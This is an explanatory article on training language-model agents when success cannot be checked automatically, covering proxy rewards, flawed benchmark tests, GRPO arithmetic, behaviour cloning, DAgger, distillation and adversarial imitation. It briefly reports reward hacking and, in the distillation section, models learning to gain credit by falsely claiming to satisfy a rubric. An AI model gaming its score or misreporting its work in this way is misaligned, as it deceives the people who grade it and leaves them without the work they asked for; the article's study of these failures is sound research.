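# Training language-model agents when success cannot be checked automatically

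## What it means for an agent's task to lack a checkable reward

A language-model agent is a large language model that works on a task by repeatedly acting and observing the result. It may browse websites, run terminal commands, call software tools or exchange messages with a person. Developers often train such agents by reinforcement learning: the model attempts a task many times, something scores the attempts, and an optimizer adjusts the model's parameters to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. This method suits mathematics and programming well, where a program can compute the score from the result. Much of the work people want from agents has no such program. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) call this a "verification gap" in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of how researchers write grading criteria for language models. Training an agent for such work requires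 finding another signal to replace the missing score and dealing with that signal's errors.

### Booking a flight, in words and symbols

Suppose a user asks an agent to book the cheapest direct flight from Boston to Chicago on 12 June. The agent opens an airline's website, reads the page, types the two cities, picks the date, reads the new page, chooses a fare, fills in the passenger's details and presses a button.

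Researchers usually describe such a task as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of acting step by step under uncertainty. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, who also use flight booking as an example, write it as a tuple $(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, T, R, \gamma, \rho_0)$. In terms of the booking:

- $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states, the conditions the environment can be in: the page on the screen, the contents of the form, the seats left, the airline's reservation database.
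- $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions, such as clicking a button, typing a date or asking the user a question.
- $T$ is the transition function. It gives the probability of each next state after an action; pressing "search" mostly leads to a list of flights and now and then to a timeout.
- $R(s,a)$ is the reward, a number for taking action $a$ in state $s$. Often it is zero until the task ends.
- $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, discounts rewards that come later, and $\rho_0$ is the distribution of starting states.

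The agent never sees the whole state. After each action it receives an observation $o_t$, which here is the new page but not the airline's database. Strictly speaking, this makes the task a *partially observable* Markov decision process, and the agent must choose its next action from everything it has seen and done so far. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) writes that history as $h_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$ and the choice as $a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_t)$. The policy $\pi$ is the language model itself, treated as a rule that gives a probability to each possible action. It is written $\pi_\theta$ to show that it depends on the model's parameters $\theta$. One complete attempt, from the opening page to the last click, is called a rollout or trajectory and written $\tau$.

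Training looks for parameters that make the expected total reward as large as possible:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\Big].$$

In *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025) contrast this with the older practice of training chatbots on human preferences, which has the same form but only one step. The model receives a prompt and gives one response, and the episode ends when that response is scored.

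Many papers on agents, including *Agentic Critical Training* (2026), write $s_t$ for the context the agent has observed rather than the true state. This notation is harmless when describing a policy but can mislead when describing a reward. Whether a flight is booked, for example, depends on the true state, which the agent's observations may not reveal.

### Unit tests and a booking form

Some programming tasks have a reward that can be checked automatically. SWE-bench, for example, is a benchmark of real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives a report and the code as it stood before the repair, and must change the code to fix the bug. Two sets of tests then run. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. The second set passes on the old code and should still pass, which helps catch changes that break something else. According to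 OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), a change counts as correct only if every test passes. Tests can also supply the reward during training. In *ECHO*, Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026) gave their terminal agents a reward of 1 if the final tests for a task passed and 0 otherwise.

A verifiable reward is a score that a program can reliably compute from the outcome. The score can measure degree as well as success or failure. For example, *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, mentions code for graphics chips that can be made to run faster, and a program can time that code as easily as it can run a test.

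When an agent makes a booking online, it fills in and submits a form, and the site displays a thank-you page. Zhang, Chen and colleagues note that a form may appear to have gone through while the agent gets no indication of whether each piece of information was right. A thank-you page that does not repeat the details looks the same for 12 June and 12 July, and someone who reads the rollout afterwards can hardly tell more than the agent could.

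The trainer has tests for the SWE-bench task but nothing comparable for the live airline site. $R$ exists in the formalism for both tasks, but it can be computed only for SWE-bench. This difference doesn't depend on what the agent can see, because the SWE-bench agent doesn't see its tests either.

The trainer can still use an estimated reward, also called a "proxy reward", which is any score that stands in for success that cannot be checked. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) states that without a verifiable signal, all reward functions are proxies. The survey warns that relying on proxies increases the risk of reward hacking, in which training raises the score without improving the quality the score stands for.

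### Five reasons a check may be missing

"Unverifiable" covers several different predicaments, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Some tasks have a definite outcome that the trainer cannot see. When an agent books a flight on a real website, the booking is either correct or not, and a database records the result, but neither the agent nor the trainer can read it. The obstacle is mainly lack of access, not the task itself. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026) describes agents that practise on synthetic copies of websites, where a program inspects the final state and returns a reward of 1 or 0. The same booking task has a verifiable reward on such a copy.

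**Some tasks have no single right answer.** If the user asks instead for a pleasant long weekend in Chicago, even full database access would not make success checkable, since many different plans would do and people would disagree about the best. *VeriGraph* (2026), which concerns agents that analyse data, includes tasks with and without a right answer in one training set. For questions with a reference answer, a language model compares the agent's findings with that answer for accuracy, completeness and invented claims. Open research tasks have no reference answer, so the grader scores relevance, analytical depth and logical soundness. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) defines non-verifiable tasks only as those with subjective criteria, such as aesthetics or creativity. That definition is too narrow for agents, because the flight booking has an objective answer but still cannot be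 checked on a live site.

A legal memo or a financial model may have a recognisable standard of quality, but one that only trained people can apply. In GDPval, a benchmark whose tasks domain experts write, trained reviewers grade each solution as a whole, an approach OpenAI calls resource-intensive. That is tolerable for an evaluation but much harder to sustain in training. Shrivastava and colleagues ran 500 training steps with 16 rollouts for each task, so even with one task per step, experts would have had to grade 8,000 rollouts.

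Some results come late or are too expensive to obtain. If an agent books a refundable fare, for example, the user learns whether that was wise only if the trip falls through. *K2-Horizon* lists a more conductive material among the objectives worth optimizing. Conductivity can be measured, but somebody may have to make the material first. Zhang, Chen and colleagues add that long sequences of tool use often end in delayed or ambiguous outcomes, which also makes it hard to work out which of the many actions caused the result (the credit assignment problem).

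**The check can misjudge good work.** A program checks the agent's work, but its result is wrong often enough to matter. This is the least obvious of the five cases because the training run looks like one with a verifiable reward.

The best-documented examples come from coding. OpenAI audited 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 that software engineers had already screened for quality. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found material faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that the task never specified. For instance, one set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the bug report, so a working repair that uses any other name crashes on import. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality that the description had left out. The auditors had deliberately picked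 problems that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% rate can't be applied to the whole benchmark; the faulty problems they found make up about 16% of all 500. OpenAI then recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the successor's tasks are broken. Some of those have the opposite fault, with tests so limited that an incomplete repair passes.

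Checks on web tasks have similar problems. WebArena, a widely used set of practice websites, compares some answers with a reference string. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) notes that exact matching rejects correct answers that are worded differently, while looser matching passes an agent that lists everything on the site. For *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), auditors reviewed 23 WebArena attempts that the benchmark had marked as failures and judged 5 of them acceptable, including one in which the agent had correctly listed the five posts it was asked to find. They found no such error among 24 recorded failures on WorkArena, whose programs directly inspect the records and fields of a business application. The samples are small, but the difference makes sense because a correct database record can take fewer forms than a correct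 sentence. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026), a human review of all 165 tasks in a smaller version of WebArena, also found a consistent gap between the recorded scores and what the agents had achieved.

### How a score changes the model

A score by itself changes nothing; an algorithm has to turn it into new parameters. Most current methods use the policy gradient, an idea that Zhang, Geng and colleagues trace to the REINFORCE algorithm of 1992. Let $R(\tau)$ be the score of a whole rollout. Then the direction in which to move the parameters is

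$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\big(R(\tau) - b\big) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\Big].$$

The gradient inside the sum points towards parameters that would make action $a_t$ more probable. The factor in front sets whether the update moves in that direction or the opposite one, and how far. The airline's website does not appear in the formula because its behaviour does not depend on $\theta$, so the trainer needs samples of that behaviour but no model of it. The baseline $b$ is an estimate of how well the agent would do anyway. As long as $b$ does not depend on the actions, subtracting it leaves the average update unchanged and makes individual updates less noisy. The difference $R(\tau) - b$, called the advantage, measures how much better this attempt went than expected.

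Something has to supply the baseline. An earlier standard method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second model of roughly the same size to predict it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper way, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, which many later agent papers use. The model attempts the same task $G$ times, each attempt gets a score $R_i$, and the group supplies its own yardstick:

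$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the group's scores and $\sigma$ their standard deviation. Every token of attempt $i$ then gets the advantage $\hat{A}_i$. (For agents, only the tokens of the agent's own actions count, since it did not write the web pages.) The full method also limits how far one update can shift the probabilities and adds a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model.

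If an agent attempts a booking eight times on a practice site where a program can check the result, and succeeds once, the scores are one 1 and seven 0s. The mean is $1/8 = 0.125$, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.125 \times 0.875} \approx 0.331$. The successful attempt gets an advantage of $0.875/0.331 \approx +2.65$, and each failed one gets $-0.125/0.331 \approx -0.38$. The advantages sum to zero. Training pushes the agent strongly towards what it did in the successful attempt and weakly away from what it did in each failed one. Some implementations divide by $n-1$ when computing the standard deviation, as the derivation in *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) does, and would get about $+2.47$ and $-0.35$.

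If all eight fail, every score equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The same happens if all eight succeed. The group has cost eight full rollouts and teaches nothing. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove a neat general version of this for right-or-wrong scores: with $k$ successes in the group, the update is

$$g = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,\big(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-\big),$$

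where $\bar{s}_+$ and $\bar{s}_-$ are the average gradient directions of the successful and the failed attempts. The factor in front is just the standard deviation of the scores. It is 0.5 for an even split of eight, 0.33 for a single success, and zero for a unanimous group.

Unanimous groups are common. An agent that succeeds at a task 5% of the time will fail every attempt in about two-thirds of groups of eight ($0.95^8 \approx 0.66$). Using about 215,000 mathematics problems with known solve rates, Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) reports that 69% of the logged groups gave no gradient in one training run with groups of only four. Agents at an early stage are very prone to this. With their smallest model, Shrivastava and colleagues often saw fewer than 15% of rollouts solve the task.

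### The same arithmetic with an unreliable score

GRPO runs the same way on estimated scores as on correct ones. In *DeepSeekMath* itself, the scores came from a reward model, which is a model trained to score outputs. The worked example shows the effect of errors in the scores.

Suppose two of the eight agents booked the right flight, but the check rejects one of them because it reported "12 June" where the reference string has "June 12". With a correct check, both would have received an advantage of $+1.73$. Now one receives $+2.65$ and the other $-0.38$, the same as the agents that failed, so training makes the model less likely to repeat a correct booking. A check that rejects every correct answer is in one way less harmful, because all the agents get the same score and their advantages are zero, but it makes the task look merely difficult. *K2-Horizon* reports that this can happen when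 the reference solution and the checking program derive the answer in the same way and share a mistake. Such shared mistakes were the leading cause of false zeros, cases in which all four attempts at a task scored as failures because of a faulty check. Other tasks that no agent solved were genuinely hard.

Suppose instead that all eight agents failed, and that a judge, a language model prompted to grade rollouts, gives seven of them 0.30 and the eighth 0.31 because it signed off politely. A verifiable reward would have given all eight the same score, so their advantages would be zero and the group would provide no learning signal. With the judge's scores, dividing by the standard deviation turns the 0.01 difference into advantages of $+2.65$ for the polite rollout and $-0.38$ for each of the others, the same as for one real success among seven failures. Dr. GRPO, a variant that drops the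 division, would give the polite rollout an advantage of less than $+0.01$. The variant therefore looks safer with a noisy judge, at least in this example, but it doesn't correct a judge that prefers politeness by a wide margin.

When a task has no checkable reward, the training signal can come from expert demonstrations, which behaviour cloning copies action by action, or from models that grade whole rollouts or single steps. It can also come from rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria for a task, or from substitute tasks that a program can check. Other sources are the environment's responses, users' reactions and corrections, and the model's own outputs.

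## Learning from expert demonstrations

Even if no program can score a flight booking, a competent person can book the flight while a recorder saves every page and click. The simplest way to learn from such recordings is behaviour cloning, which treats them as ordinary supervised training data. Given $n$ demonstrations, the trainer looks for the parameters that minimize

$$L_{\text{BC}}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \log \pi_\theta(a_t^i \mid h_t^i).$$

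Here $h_t^i$ is everything the expert had seen and done by step $t$ of demonstration $i$, and $a_t^i$ is what the expert did next. The loss is small when the model gives the expert's actions a high probability. For a language model, an action is a string of tokens, so each logarithm is a sum of token log-probabilities.

The formula has the same $\log \pi_\theta$ term as the policy gradient but contains no reward. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) explains that reinforcement learning weights each of the learner's own actions by its advantage, while cloning gives every expert action a weight of 1. Instead of using a reward, cloning assumes that the expert's actions are worth copying, so if the expert clicked the wrong menu and went back, the model learns to do that too.

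A weight of 1 also gives the model no information about which alternatives are bad. *Agentic-DPO* (2026) adds this information by training the model, at each recorded state, to prefer the expert's action to a plausible mistake. On τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, a 9-billion-parameter model scored 21.7% with cloning and 41.4% with Agentic-DPO, which matched GRPO on the same model.

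### People, stronger models and filtered attempts

The most direct source of demonstrations is people. AgentNet, for instance, is an open dataset of people operating desktop computers. Recording people is slow, so many developers use a stronger model as the expert. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) uses 5,000 published rollouts of Claude 3.7 Sonnet repairing software.

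Trainers can also let an agent attempt many tasks and keep only the good attempts, a practice known as rejection sampling. Lauffer's team kept the rollouts whose repairs passed all the unit tests. Without tests, a judge must filter the attempts, so cloning then depends on an estimated reward even though none appears in the loss.

A rollout can reach a correct outcome and still contain steps that aren't worth copying. Lauffer and colleagues found that some rollouts passed the tests but contained long loops, typically of an agent reading the same files chunk by chunk. Training on these rollouts severely damaged the model, so they discarded any rollout with the same action three times in a row or at least 20 consecutive file-reading commands.

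### How small errors add up

If mistakes can't be undone, a cloned agent that picks a wrong action 2% of the time will complete a 50-step booking correctly with probability $0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$. On a 10-step task, the same agent would succeed about 82% of the time.

This arithmetic is too pessimistic in one way, because real websites have a back button. But the agent may not learn from the demonstrations how to recover from a mistake. If the expert never selects the wrong airport, the demonstrations contain no example of what to do on the page that follows, and the agent's error rate there may be far above 2%. Researchers call this mismatch between training and deployment states covariate shift. Lauffer's team converted rollouts into numerical representations and found that the student's representations drifted further from the expert's as a task went on.

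Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Let each step carry a cost between 0 and 1, let $C(\pi)$ be the expected total cost over $T$ steps, and let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the cloned policy $\hat\pi$ differs from the expert $\pi^*$ on states *the expert* visits. Then

$$C(\hat\pi) \le C(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon.$$

One factor of $T$ comes from the number of chances to leave the expert's path, and the other from the number of remaining steps that a departure can spoil. The bound assumes almost nothing about the task or the learner, and some tasks reach it. For 50 steps and a 2% error, the bound allows an extra cost of $2500 \times 0.02 = 50$, which is the largest cost possible, so it guarantees nothing.

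The standard remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The trainer first clones the expert, then lets the clone act and asks the expert what they would have done in each state it reached. Those answers join the dataset, the trainer fits a new policy to all of it, and the cycle repeats. With enough rounds, one of the resulting policies satisfies

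$$C(\hat\pi) \le C(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon_N + O(1).$$

Here $\varepsilon_N$ is the error of the best single policy on the states collected over all $N$ rounds, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. With $u = 1$ and the same 2% error, the main term falls from 50 to 1. But the expert can't undo some mistakes, such as buying a non-refundable ticket for the wrong day. In such cases $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the improvement disappears. The proof also requires an expert who is available throughout training, a number of rounds that grows roughly with $uT$, unlimited samples in each round, and a strongly convex loss, which neural networks do not generally have.

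For years these two bounds were the usual argument for bringing the expert back during training. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the gap is smaller than it looks. They analysed cloning with the logarithmic loss given above, where earlier work had counted wrong actions. In terms of reward, they proved that with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

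where $R$ is the largest possible total reward and $|\Pi|$ the number of policies the model could represent. The length of the task does not appear. For a booking that earns 1 or 0 at the end, $R$ is 1 whether it takes 5 steps or 50.

This result is consistent with the earlier theorem. Ross and Bagnell started from a fixed error rate per step and calculated the resulting loss in performance. Foster and colleagues started from a number of demonstrations and bounded the probability that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in a rollout. The agent with a 2% error rate per step still fails 64% of its 50-step bookings, but Foster and colleagues' result changes the estimate of how many demonstrations would prevent those failures. Under their assumptions, a long task need not require more demonstrations than a short one.

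Those assumptions are demanding. The expert must be deterministic; otherwise, the shortfall shrinks with $1/\sqrt{n}$, much more slowly than $1/n$. The same parameters must be used at every step, as they are in language models. The learner must also be able to represent the expert exactly, which is doubtful when a small model copies a much larger one. Foster's team met this last condition in their experiments by giving the learner the same network architecture as the expert, and the learner's shortfall stayed flat as they lengthened a walking simulation and an Atari game. It grew with length on a bracket-matching task, where longer strings required a more complex expert. They also proved that, under their assumptions, no method that consults the expert during training can improve on cloning for every class of policies. They still expect consulting the expert to help in practice, for reasons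 specific to each problem, so whether it helps language-model agents needs to be tested experimentally.

### Correcting the states the learner reaches

The experiments so far favour training on a teacher's corrections. Li's team adapted DAgger to agents that repair software. At each turn, a random draw decides whether the student or the teacher acts, and the teacher's probability of acting falls during training. Whichever one acts, the teacher also states what it would have done, and the student trains only on those answers. The teacher's early turns keep rollouts from getting stuck before they reach anything worth learning from.

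Li and colleagues used DAgger with a 30-billion-parameter teacher to train students of 4 and 8 billion parameters, which solved 27.3% and 29.8% of SWE-bench Verified. On-policy distillation, the strongest alternative they trained, reached 23.4% and 26.2%. The audits described earlier found faults in the benchmark, but these affect both methods. The comparison with GRPO is less even because the GRPO runs used 293 selected training tasks, while DAgger had 2,338 available. The unit tests were used to grade the finished agents but not in the DAgger loss, so the same method could train agents for work that cannot be tested, provided the teacher is good at it.

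Lauffer's team used a simpler handover. The student starts a task, the expert takes over at a random turn and finishes it, and the loss is computed only on the expert's turns. In one example, the student spent 29 turns failing to find a bug before the expert found it, fixed it and tested the fix. Compared with cloning complete expert rollouts, this method raised scores on SWE-bench Verified by a relative 14% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 13% for a 32-billion-parameter one. The larger model solved 40.0% of the tasks. A competing model trained on a similar number of pure expert rollouts scored 36.4% when Lauffer's team tested it, but its developers reported 40.2%, so test conditions can change a score by as much as the gap between the two models.

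When an expert takes over from the agent and finishes the task, tests can check the outcome. In DAgger, the expert's advice is often not carried out, so nobody learns whether it would have worked. If a task has no tests, taking over has this advantage only to the extent that a judge can assess the final result.

Learning to correct mistakes also requires examples of the mistakes agents make, which differ from those people make. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared human and agent mistakes in operating a computer through its screen. Errors in the existing training data were mostly immediately visible slips, such as missed clicks. Agents more often misjudged the plan or their own progress, and these mistakes became apparent only several steps later.

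Their remedy is to generate examples of agents recovering from mistakes. Existing agents make four attempts at each of 20,000 tasks, and a judge sorts the attempts into successes and failures. A second model compares each failure with neighbouring attempts, finds the step that went wrong and writes advice. The system then replays the task up to that step, and a recovery agent tries again using the advice. The system also extends successful attempts from their weakest steps to provoke new failures. The training examples leave out the advice, so the student must learn to recover without it.

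To separate the effect of the data from its quantity, Bu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 100,000 examples from four different mixtures. They measured success on OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 desktop tasks:

| Training data | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Human steps without reflection on errors | 15.3% |
| 90% those steps, 10% human reflection on errors | 16.1% |
| 90% those steps, 10% synthesized recoveries | 18.8% |
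| Synthesized data throughout | 21.4% |

Replacing a tenth of the data with recoveries from agents' errors therefore did several times as much as replacing it with people's reflections on their own. More was not better: when recoveries made up 30% of the synthesized data, success fell to 14.8%, below the result with none. The errors in this study came from three other agents and not from the model in training, so they match its weaknesses only in so far as agents fail alike. (Training on the results of alternative actions, the subject of the next section, also improves on imitation and needs no expert to comment on them.)

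### A teacher that scores every token

DAgger gives the student one recommended action per state. If the trainer can read the teacher's probabilities, the teacher can grade every token the student writes. This is on-policy distillation. The student produces a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, and the loss compares the two models' predictions at each position:

$$L_{\text{OPD}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t} D\big(\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}),\ \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

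$D$ is a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it is zero when they agree.

In one common version, each token the student generates gets a score of $\log(\pi_{\text{teacher}}/\pi_\theta)$. Suppose the student is filling in a date and gives "June" and "July" a probability of 0.5 each, while the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The score is $\log(0.9/0.5) \approx +0.59$ if the student generates "June" and $\log(0.1/0.5) \approx -1.61$ if it generates "July". These scores work like advantages in the policy gradient, except that each token has its own and they can be computed before the task ends.

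Li's team points out two practical weaknesses of the method. It needs the teacher's token probabilities, which many commercial models do not reveal. Also, a weak student's early rollouts on long tasks soon go wrong, so the teacher ends up grading the rest of attempts that can no longer succeed.

Distillation can prepare a model for reinforcement learning on an estimated reward. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, tested this on open questions in health and science, for which a judge grades answers against a rubric. During distillation the teacher sees the rubric and the student doesn't, so the teacher's probabilities carry information about what a good answer contains. Reinforcement learning on the rubric score follows. (A model can also teach itself in this way if one copy sees extra information, such as a user's correction.)

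On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, an independent judge gave a 7-billion-parameter model the following average scores, where 1 means a full set of criteria met:

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Distillation only | 0.582 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.583 |
| Cloning the teacher's answers, then reinforcement learning | 0.607 |
| Distillation, then reinforcement learning | 0.673 |

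The combination also came first on the other two benchmarks. Wang and colleagues report that distillation alone levelled off well below the teacher and never caught up with direct reinforcement learning. Direct reinforcement learning did stay ahead under the judge that supplied the training rewards, but on the science questions the independent judge scored distillation higher, at 0.705 against 0.651.

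Cloning seems to limit later improvement. For two of the three models tested, longer cloning led to lower scores after reinforcement learning. Cloning also reduced the variety of outputs in the one model where the team measured it. This is a plausible cause of the lower scores, because GRPO learns only from differences between attempts, though Wang's team does not claim to have shown it. In the runs that started from cloning, the models also learned to gain credit by falsely claiming to satisfy the rubric. All these tasks end after a single answer, and long agent rollouts would add the problem of early attempts that have almost no chance of success.

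### Turning demonstrations into a reward

Instead of copying what the expert did, a trainer can try to infer what the expert was aiming at. Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward function under which the expert's behaviour is close to the best possible, and then trains an agent to maximize it. In the adversarial form, the reward comes from a second model, called a discriminator or critic, that learns to tell the expert's behaviour from the learner's. *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher* (2026), which combines such a reward with distillation, gives the critic an objective that amounts to

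$$\max_D\ \sum_{s,a}\Big(\rho_E(s,a)\,\log D(s,a) + \rho_\pi(s,a)\,\log\big(1-D(s,a)\big)\Big).$$

$\rho_E$ and $\rho_\pi$ describe how often the expert and the learner take action $a$ in state $s$, and $D$ is the critic's estimate of the probability that the pair $(s, a)$ came from the expert. The learner receives a higher reward for actions that the critic rates as more likely to be the expert's. The learner and critic train in alternation, so the reward changes as the learner improves.

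A perfect critic would output $\rho_E/(\rho_E+\rho_\pi)$, where $\rho_E$ and $\rho_\pi$ are how often the expert and the learner take a given action. If the learner takes an action twice as often as the expert, the output is $1/3$, and the learner has a reason to take it less often. Once the two behave identically, the output is $1/2$ everywhere and the learner has nothing left to learn. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) notes that GAIL, the best-known method of this kind, amounts to minimizing the Jensen–Shannon divergence, another measure of the distance between two distributions.

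The critic's task is to detect differences between the agent and the expert, some of which do not matter. An agent that books every flight correctly but words its notes differently from the expert is easy to tell apart and would earn a low reward. *TAD* (2026), which applies adversarial imitation to robots, also acknowledges that a discriminator's accuracy and task success can diverge.

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, applied the idea to language models that reason before they answer. Their method, RARO, uses one model as both policy and critic. The policy answers a question, and the critic compares that answer with the expert's and must either pick out the expert's or declare a tie. The critic scores 1 if it chooses correctly, the policy scores 1 if the critic chooses wrongly, and each gets a partial reward for a tie. GRPO trains both roles, and a store of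 past answers keeps the critic from forgetting weaknesses it has learned to detect.

Cai's team compared RARO with cloning and, where a program could check the answers, with training on a verifiable reward. Countdown is a puzzle where the model must combine four numbers to make 24, and DeepMath is a collection of mathematics problems. The poetry figure is how often GPT-5, acting as judge, preferred the model's poem to the expert's.

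| Task and model size | Untrained | Cloning | RARO | Verifiable reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion | 2.0% | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 7 billion | 44.2% | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, 7 billion | 1.2% | 5.9% | 25.0% | none |

Cloning did not help on DeepMath because the demonstrations contained answers without the reasoning that led to them. The critic needs only the answers, and the policy can learn its own reasoning. This also matters for office work, where a firm may have thousands of finished memos but no record of how people wrote them.

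On DeepMath, RARO needed both its store of past answers and its side-by-side comparison to score much higher than cloning. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it scored 41.3%, compared with 35.7% for cloning. Its score fell to 35.4% without the store and 36.9% without the comparison. The poetry result also depends on another model's judgments of quality. Cai and colleagues tested only single answers, not rollouts. A critic comparing two 50-step bookings could base its judgment on many more incidental differences, such as the order in which the agent filled in the form.

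### Whether an imitator can outdo its expert

A common objection to all these methods is that an imitator can at best equal its expert. This is roughly right for plain cloning, because the loss is lowest when the model reproduces the expert's choices, including the mistakes, and the theorems above only bound how far the learner falls short. The distilled students that levelled off below their teacher are consistent with this.

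An imitator can surpass its expert if it trains only on the expert's successes. If an expert books the right flight in six of ten attempts and the trainer keeps only those six, a perfect imitator of them would get that booking right every time. This filtering is a form of reinforcement learning, because it multiplies each rollout's term in the cloning loss by a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure. When the rollouts come from the model being trained, the resulting update is the policy gradient with that reward and a baseline of zero. Filtering can't help with tasks the expert always fails, because it leaves no demonstrations to imitate.

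Bu's results suggest that this works for agents. The three agents that supplied the initial attempts scored 27.3%, 28.2% and 35.2% on OSWorld. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on the full synthesized dataset scored 47.4%. Before this training, a model of that size from the same family scored 3.9%. The dataset also included the advised recoveries, so the comparison with the three agents would be weaker evidence if the recovery agent were much stronger than they were. The student copied only steps that had passed the critics, which were also models and whose judgments differed from those of human annotators about one time in ten.

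## Early experience: learning from the results of alternative actions

Recordings of an expert don't show what would have happened if the expert had acted differently, so Zhang and colleagues let the agent try other actions during training and learn from the results. They call this early experience. It needs no score for the agent's attempts, because the training signal is what the environment returns, such as the next page, an error message or tool output.

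### Trying other actions at each recorded step

The method starts from expert demonstrations, cut into pairs of a state $s_i$ and the expert's action $a_i$. At each $s_i$ the untrained agent proposes $K$ other actions, $a_i^1, \ldots, a_i^K$. The trainer executes each one from that same state and records the state $s_i^j$ that results. This produces a second dataset,

$$\mathcal{D}_{\text{rollout}} = \{(s_i, a_i^j, s_i^j)\},$$

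with up to $K$ new examples for every step the expert took.

Suppose the expert typed "12 June" into the date field. The agent might instead type "31 June", leave the field empty or open the hotels page. The trainer would record the results, which nobody has to grade: an invalid-date message, a request to fill in the field and a list of hotels.

The method of choosing alternative actions varied between environments. On the WebArena practice sites, the model proposed five actions at each step. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, the researchers drew eight at random from the list of permitted actions, so those alternatives were not the agent's own mistakes. In TravelPlanner, where the agent fills in an itinerary within a budget, they executed every valid action. This produced more than 70,000 recorded transitions from 45 expert plans with a total of 1,395 steps.

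### Predicting the next state, then cloning

A world model predicts how an environment will respond to an action. Developers often build one as a separate simulator that an agent can consult while planning. Implicit world modelling instead trains the agent's own parameters on the prediction task, with the loss

$$L_{\text{IWM}}(\theta) = -\sum_{(s_i,\,a_i^j,\,s_i^j)} \log p_\theta(s_i^j \mid s_i, a_i^j).$$

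States are text, so predicting the next state is ordinary next-token prediction. For example, given the booking page and the action of typing "31 June", the model learns to produce the error message. The dataset also includes the expert's own transitions. The trainer then fine-tunes the same model on the demonstrations with the behaviour-cloning loss. The finished agent doesn't explicitly predict states when choosing actions, so any benefit comes from how the first stage changed its parameters.

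Raw web pages make poor prediction targets because most of their text is irrelevant to the task. Zhang and colleagues had the model predict a short summary of the next page in WebArena and in WebShop, a simulated online shop. In question-answering tasks, they had it predict summaries of retrieved documents, after finding that predicting the full text worked less well.

The world-modelling stage makes one pass through its data, and cloning uses the remaining updates. The total number of updates is the same as for the cloning baseline, so longer training does not explain the gains.

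### Explaining why the expert's action was better

The other method, self-reflection, uses the recorded results to write explanations. A prompt gives the model the situation, the expert's action and its result, and the alternatives with their results. It asks for an internal monologue that justifies the expert's choice. If $c_i^j$ is the explanation, the loss is

$$L_{\text{SR}}(\theta) = -\sum_{(s_i,\,a_i^j,\,c_i^j)} \log p_\theta(c_i^j, a_i \mid s_i).$$

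The model learns to produce the explanation and then the expert's action. The trainer mixes these examples with the original demonstrations.

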